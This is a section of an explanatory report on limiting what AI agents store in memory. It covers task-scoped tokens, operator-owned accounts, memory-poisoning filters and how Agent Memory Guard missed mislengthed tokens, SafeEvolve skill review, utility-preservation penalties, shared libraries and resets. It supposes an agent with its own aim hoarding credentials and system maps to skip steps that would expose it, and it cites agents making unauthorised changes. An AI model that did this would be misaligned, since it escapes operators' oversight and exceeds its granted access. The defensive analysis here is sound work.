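Skills are the least useful of the three, because they are the easiest to replace and mostly save steps that nobody else would have seen. Credentials lose all their value as soon as they expire or someone revokes them, but until then they can save the most conspicuous steps in a plan. In a company that seldom changes its software, knowledge of systems is probably the most durable kind. For someone after the customer records, the script might save a few minutes and the map a few hours of searching. The token would save having to ask the administrator for access, the step most likely to have exposed the plan.

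## Limits on what an agent may keep

Different kinds of capital in an agent's memory need different limits. An issuer can make a credential expire, but nobody can cancel a script once it has been copied, so someone has to check the script before the agent saves it. The table lists a limit for each kind of capital.

| Kind of capital | Limit | Main cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A credential that works for one task and then expires | Delays and more requests for approval |
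| Contacts | Accounts that the operator owns | A new agent inherits trust it hasn't earned |
| Facts | An expiry date and a record of the source | Rechecking things that haven't changed |
| Skills | Review before saving, and a label for the tasks they suit | Losing useful steps along with unsafe ones |

### Access that ends with the task

Stored credentials would help a later goal most, so they are the first thing to limit. Suppose the office agent has to publish a page with a credential that works only for that task:

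1. The agent proves its identity to a service outside the model.
2. The service checks what the user approved. It then issues a token for one action (publishing) on one page, valid for 30 minutes.
3. The web server compares every request with that action and page, and rejects anything else.
4. The token expires, which makes any copy in the memory store useless.

Over forty such tasks, the agent would hold a working token for 20 hours in total, compared with 8,760 hours for a token that lasts a year. Someone who stole the store at a random moment in that year would have about a 0.2% chance of finding a working token, instead of being certain to find one.

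A credential that an agent keeps needs more limits than an expiry date. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) uses a broad token for comparison, which names its task and expires but doesn't restrict actions or resources. The narrower tokens restrict both, using a list that the researchers wrote for each task. One version also requires a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. That protection would fail if the agent saved the key next to the token.

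*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes it as crucial that infrastructure outside the model controls access, because if the model did, anyone who hijacked it would get access too.

The agent still keeps the identity it uses to apply for tokens. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends separating this identity from any authority to act, so that it doesn't give access to everything. An agent with an aim of its own would then have to apply again for each kind of access, a conspicuous step that a stored token would have let it skip.

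The main drawback is that someone has to work out what a task needs before it starts. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) uses a classifier that reads the task description in advance, when a hijacked agent can't yet influence the result. If the classifier leaves out a system the task needs, the agent has to stop and ask.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in its blog post *Back to the Future* that frequent requests can cause "consent fatigue". People who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" by reflex, so their approval means very little. At three requests per task, the office agent would make 120 requests over its forty tasks.

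Short-lived tokens also don't limit the data the agent carries between tasks in its notes, as in the earlier example with ten systems.

### Accounts that the operator owns

Many people give an agent their own password, but NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. The office agent would then write from a company-owned mailbox, under a name that shows whom it works for. If the company replaced the agent, it could close the mailbox or pass it on, and would keep the correspondence either way.

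Closing the mailbox might not close accounts that the agent had opened elsewhere with that address, so the company would also need a list of those accounts. Colleagues' trust is also tied to the mailbox, so a new model that takes over the address benefits from its predecessor's good record even if it is less careful.

NIST's formal work on agent identity is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper, proposes a project to apply existing standards to agents within companies. Candidate standards include OAuth and SCIM. SCIM is a standard for managing accounts across many systems, and companies could use it to create, update and revoke agents' identities.

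The draft also contains two questions directly relevant to accumulation. One is how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. The other is how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user has a right to see the result. Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the draft in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a talk scheduled for 10 November.

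The draft gives useful guidance on tokens and accounts but does not discuss what an agent may remember. It also excludes retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the model's context. It offers little on saved skills and notes beyond a plan to track where an agent's data came from.

### Filters, sources and expiry dates

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security, lists memory poisoning among the ten main risks for agentic applications. OWASP's reference defence against it, Agent Memory Guard, is a program that sits between an agent and its memory store and checks everything the agent reads or writes. Depending on the operator's rules, it can allow an entry, black out part of it, quarantine it or block it.

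Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports a test on 40 attacks and 15 harmless samples. The program caught 37 of the attacks (92.5%) and raised no false alarms. With only 15 harmless samples, though, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 18%.

Two of the three attacks the program missed involved access tokens. The program recognises a token by its opening characters and exact length. One was a GitHub token with 37 characters after the opening instead of the expected 36, and the other was a Google key with 38 instead of 35. The project's leader, Vaishnavi Gudur, said that exact lengths reduce false alarms but go out of date when providers change their formats. An attacker could also disguise a secret by encoding it or splitting it up. A filter like this is worth having as a backup, but the company would be safer if long-lived tokens never reached the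 agent's context.

A filter can't detect whether an ordinary fact is still true. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that memory can become "silently authoritative" when an agent reuses something from a passing interaction as established knowledge. They recommend showing dates and conflicting sources for retrieved documents, which would also help with an agent's notes. An entry in the office agent's map could record who reported the fact, when they reported it, and the date after which the agent must check it again.

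Rechecking takes time and usually finds no change. If a fact has a 2% chance of going out of date each week, an agent that rechecks it at a ten-week expiry date will find it unchanged 82% of the time. Short expiry dates make sense for facts that could cause expensive mistakes if they were out of date, such as a supplier's bank details, and longer ones make sense for the rest.

A source record can also determine what the agent may do with a fact. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that trusts only what the user typed or confirmed and hides everything else from the main model behind placeholders. When the agent needs a hidden value, a person or a checking model reviews the exact value with its source and decides whether to release it. The researchers observed no successful attacks on a benchmark of attacks that lie dormant in memory until a later session.

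However, a trusted label in this system records where a value came from and who approved it, not whether it is correct. Approvals do not expire, so a system meant to limit what memory can do also creates standing permissions. For example, once someone has confirmed a supplier's account number for the payment tool, the agent can use it with that tool again, even for a different amount or purpose.

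### Reviewing skills with SafeEvolve

Mao and colleagues, whose experiment showed unsafe skills carrying harm into new sessions, also built a safeguard called SafeEvolve. It checks a skill both when the agent saves it and when a later task uses it:

1. A critic (a language model) reads the new skill together with its history. It gives the skill a risk score from 0 to 1 and marks the unsafe passages.
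2. A second component, the deleter, removes those passages or narrows a rule that is too general. It can't add any text. The repaired version replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk score, and otherwise the original goes into the library with the critic's findings attached.
3. When a later task searches the library, SafeEvolve ranks the skills by estimated usefulness minus risk.
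4. If the task ends in harm, every skill it retrieved gets a mark against it. SafeEvolve retires a skill that collects too many marks, scores too high on risk or proves too little use.

The researchers tested SafeEvolve on the OpenClaw agent with two methods of saving skills. The table gives percentages of the harmless tasks in the new session.

| Safeguard | Caused harm | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Completed |
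|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 35.3 | 53.3 |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0 | 8.7 | 40.7 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3 | 11.3 | 52.0 |
| SecureClaw | 4.7 | 24.7 | 60.0 |
| Usefulness signals only | 8.0 | 30.7 | 72.0 |

SafeEvolve cut harm by about four-fifths, but the agent also completed fewer tasks in the new session. Its success on harmless tasks during the learning period barely changed (58.4% to 58.0%). Mao and colleagues think the repairs sometimes removed steps that later tasks needed. The UP version tests each repaired skill on a few harmless tasks before accepting it, which recovered most of the loss.

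Each row covers only 150 tasks, so SafeEvolve's 4.0% is six harmful tasks and SecureClaw's 4.7% is seven. SecureClaw, an existing set of rule-based protections for OpenClaw, therefore prevented harm about as well and let the agent complete far more work. SafeEvolve's clearer advantage is a smaller share of unsafe skills in the library, which would matter if an agent without SecureClaw's protections used the same skills later. Even so, 18.8% of the skills saved under SafeEvolve were unsafe, compared with 37.4% without it.

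In the last row, the same controls received information only about whether skills were useful. Harm still fell to 8.0%, and the agent completed more tasks than in any other row. Much of the benefit may therefore come from removing bad skills of any kind rather than from detecting dangerous ones.

When the deleter narrows a general rule, it adds a kind of scope label. But in the experiments with permission notes, narrow wording did little to keep agents from acting too broadly. A label will probably work better if the harness enforces it, for example by refusing to load a website skill during a payment task.

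### Penalising gains in what an agent could do

All these limits require someone to decide which kinds of item are risky. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and two colleagues proposed in 2020, instead penalises an agent for changing what it could achieve. The designer chooses several auxiliary goals, which are not goals that the agent is supposed to pursue. As Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set it out, the penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is

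$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)\,\big|$$

Here $a_0$ is a baseline action, such as doing nothing, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could achieve for auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$. The agent's reward becomes

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}$$

where $R$ is the ordinary reward and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent should be. The vertical bars in the penalty mean that gains count as much as losses. A penalty on losses alone would leave the agent free to collect any amount of access.

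Suppose the office agent has finished a task and can save its script, its token or nothing. The values below are invented for a case where the agent can do only what its stored items allow.

| Auxiliary goal | Save nothing | Save the script | Save the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a page | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Read the payroll | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Draft a document | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1 | 10 |

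The values for saving nothing add up to 10. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × 1/10 = 0.05 for saving the script and 0.5 for saving the token. If saving either one would earn 0.2 in ordinary reward, the agent would save the script but not the token.

So far the penalty does what the company wants, but it also discourages deleting what is stored. Once the token is in the store, doing nothing means keeping it. The baseline values now add up to 20, and deleting the token would incur a penalty of 0.5 × 10/20 = 0.25. The penalty can also depend on the order in which items are saved. In the POWER example, the token added twice as much to a store that already held the script, so a penalty based on those figures would also double.

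A more basic difficulty is that companies give agents memory to increase what they can do, so the penalty would also apply to useful gains. A designer could avoid this by choosing only auxiliary goals that the agent should never be able to achieve, such as reading the payroll. But the penalty would then be close to a list of forbidden actions, which a permission system can enforce more directly.

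The penalty also misses some harm to other people. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the options this method protects are the agent's own. Saving a customer's medical details might not let the office agent achieve anything new, so the penalty could be zero even though the details might leak.

No published test seems to have applied the penalty to what a language-model agent saves. Overman and Bayati came closest, but they replaced attainable utility with scores from overseers, such as smaller models, and did not test memory. With that change, weaker overseers restrained a stronger coding agent that was set up to misbehave. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured side effects in office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs across 11 leading models, but it did not measure changes in what the agents could achieve.

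### Keeping skills in a shared library

Another option is for the company to keep the skills and give each session very few of them. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that learning and competence are separable, and that a central learning process can draw on the experience of many agents. He describes a world of AI services that perform bounded tasks, where agents are one kind of product.

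For memory, this would mean that the office agent sends its transcripts to a central library and keeps nothing itself. Reviewers turn the transcripts into skills and test them. When a new task arrives, the harness supplies only the skills and facts the task requires. If an agent developed its own aim during a publishing task, it would have the publishing script but no map of the payroll system.

Restricting an agent to the notes its task needs is difficult because people don't always know in advance what those are. A library that supplied only notes about invoicing might leave out the database's Sunday-night outages, which explained the office agent's failed Monday reports.

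This arrangement moves the capital from the individual session to whoever runs the library. Jiang and colleagues' work shows how much a library can hold. They had communities of up to 90 agents build shared knowledge for a customer-service benchmark. A fresh agent with no memory of its own then did significantly better on new telecom tasks when it could use that knowledge, so all the benefit came from the library.

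Centralising skills also makes review more important. Suppose 100 agents each save one bad skill a year. If every agent has its own store, each bad skill affects only that agent, making 100 cases in total. If all the skills go into one library and 20 agents use each one, the total without review would be 100 × 20 = 2,000. Reviewers would have to catch 95% of the bad skills to bring the total back down to 100.

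A company may still prefer the library, because it can inspect one collection more easily than a hundred and can withdraw a bad skill from every agent at once. The library protects better against an agent pursuing its own aim than against a thief or a dishonest owner. Drexler lists empowering bad actors among the risks of AI services. If a software vendor ran one library for many companies, the vendor could acquire maps of all their systems.

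### Full resets and selective memory

The simplest limit is to erase the store after every task. Ding and colleagues explain that this is appealing because a designer can reason about one session at a time, checking only that the current instructions are clean and the current actions are authorised. If the store persists, the designer also has to consider everything that earlier sessions saved.

For comparison, Mao and colleagues ran OpenClaw without saved skills, which amounts to a full reset after every task. According to a second judging model, it then caused no harm in the new session but completed only 24% of the tasks. With the two methods of saving skills that they later used to test SafeEvolve, it completed 55% on average and caused harm in 24%. Half of the tasks it learned from were attacks, so a full reset would prevent less harm in ordinary work.

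Less frequent resets let the agent keep more of what it has learned. In the earlier example, each session had a 1% chance of saving a harmful note. Erasing the store every ten sessions would keep the chance that it contains one below 10%, but the agent would have to relearn its work after each reset. A review that caught 80% of harmful notes would lower the chance after 100 sessions from 63% to 18% and could leave most of the useful notes in place.

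An operator can also return to an earlier copy of the store, and Agent Memory Guard saves copies for this purpose. But if a bad note dates from day 10 and the operator finds it on day 40, going back to day 9 also erases a month of good notes. Deleting only the bad note keeps the good ones, but this works only if the operator can find every summary and skill the agent derived from it. Ding and colleagues call this kind of recovery the rarest capability in the lifecycle of stored information.

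A reset also erases warnings, including any that might have stopped the coding assistant in the November 2026 incident from reading the whole password file each time. Such warnings reduced harm in SafeEvolve. When Mao and colleagues stopped it from marking skills that had led to harm, the share of harmless learning tasks that ended in harm rose from 4.4% to 8.2%.

How the agent words a warning may also matter. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models became more likely to repeat a failed command when a record of the failure was in their context, and that telling them not to repeat it didn't help. The paper attributes this to the form of the record rather than to a failure to understand it. The study tested small models in single sessions, so it may not apply to warnings that a large model saves for later. Still, it might be safer to save "read only the GitLab line" than a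 copy of the command that exposed the whole file.

A company that erases its agent's memory store can still keep warnings like this one in the standing instructions that the harness loads at the start of every session. Those instructions are also a small memory store, but a person decides what goes into them.
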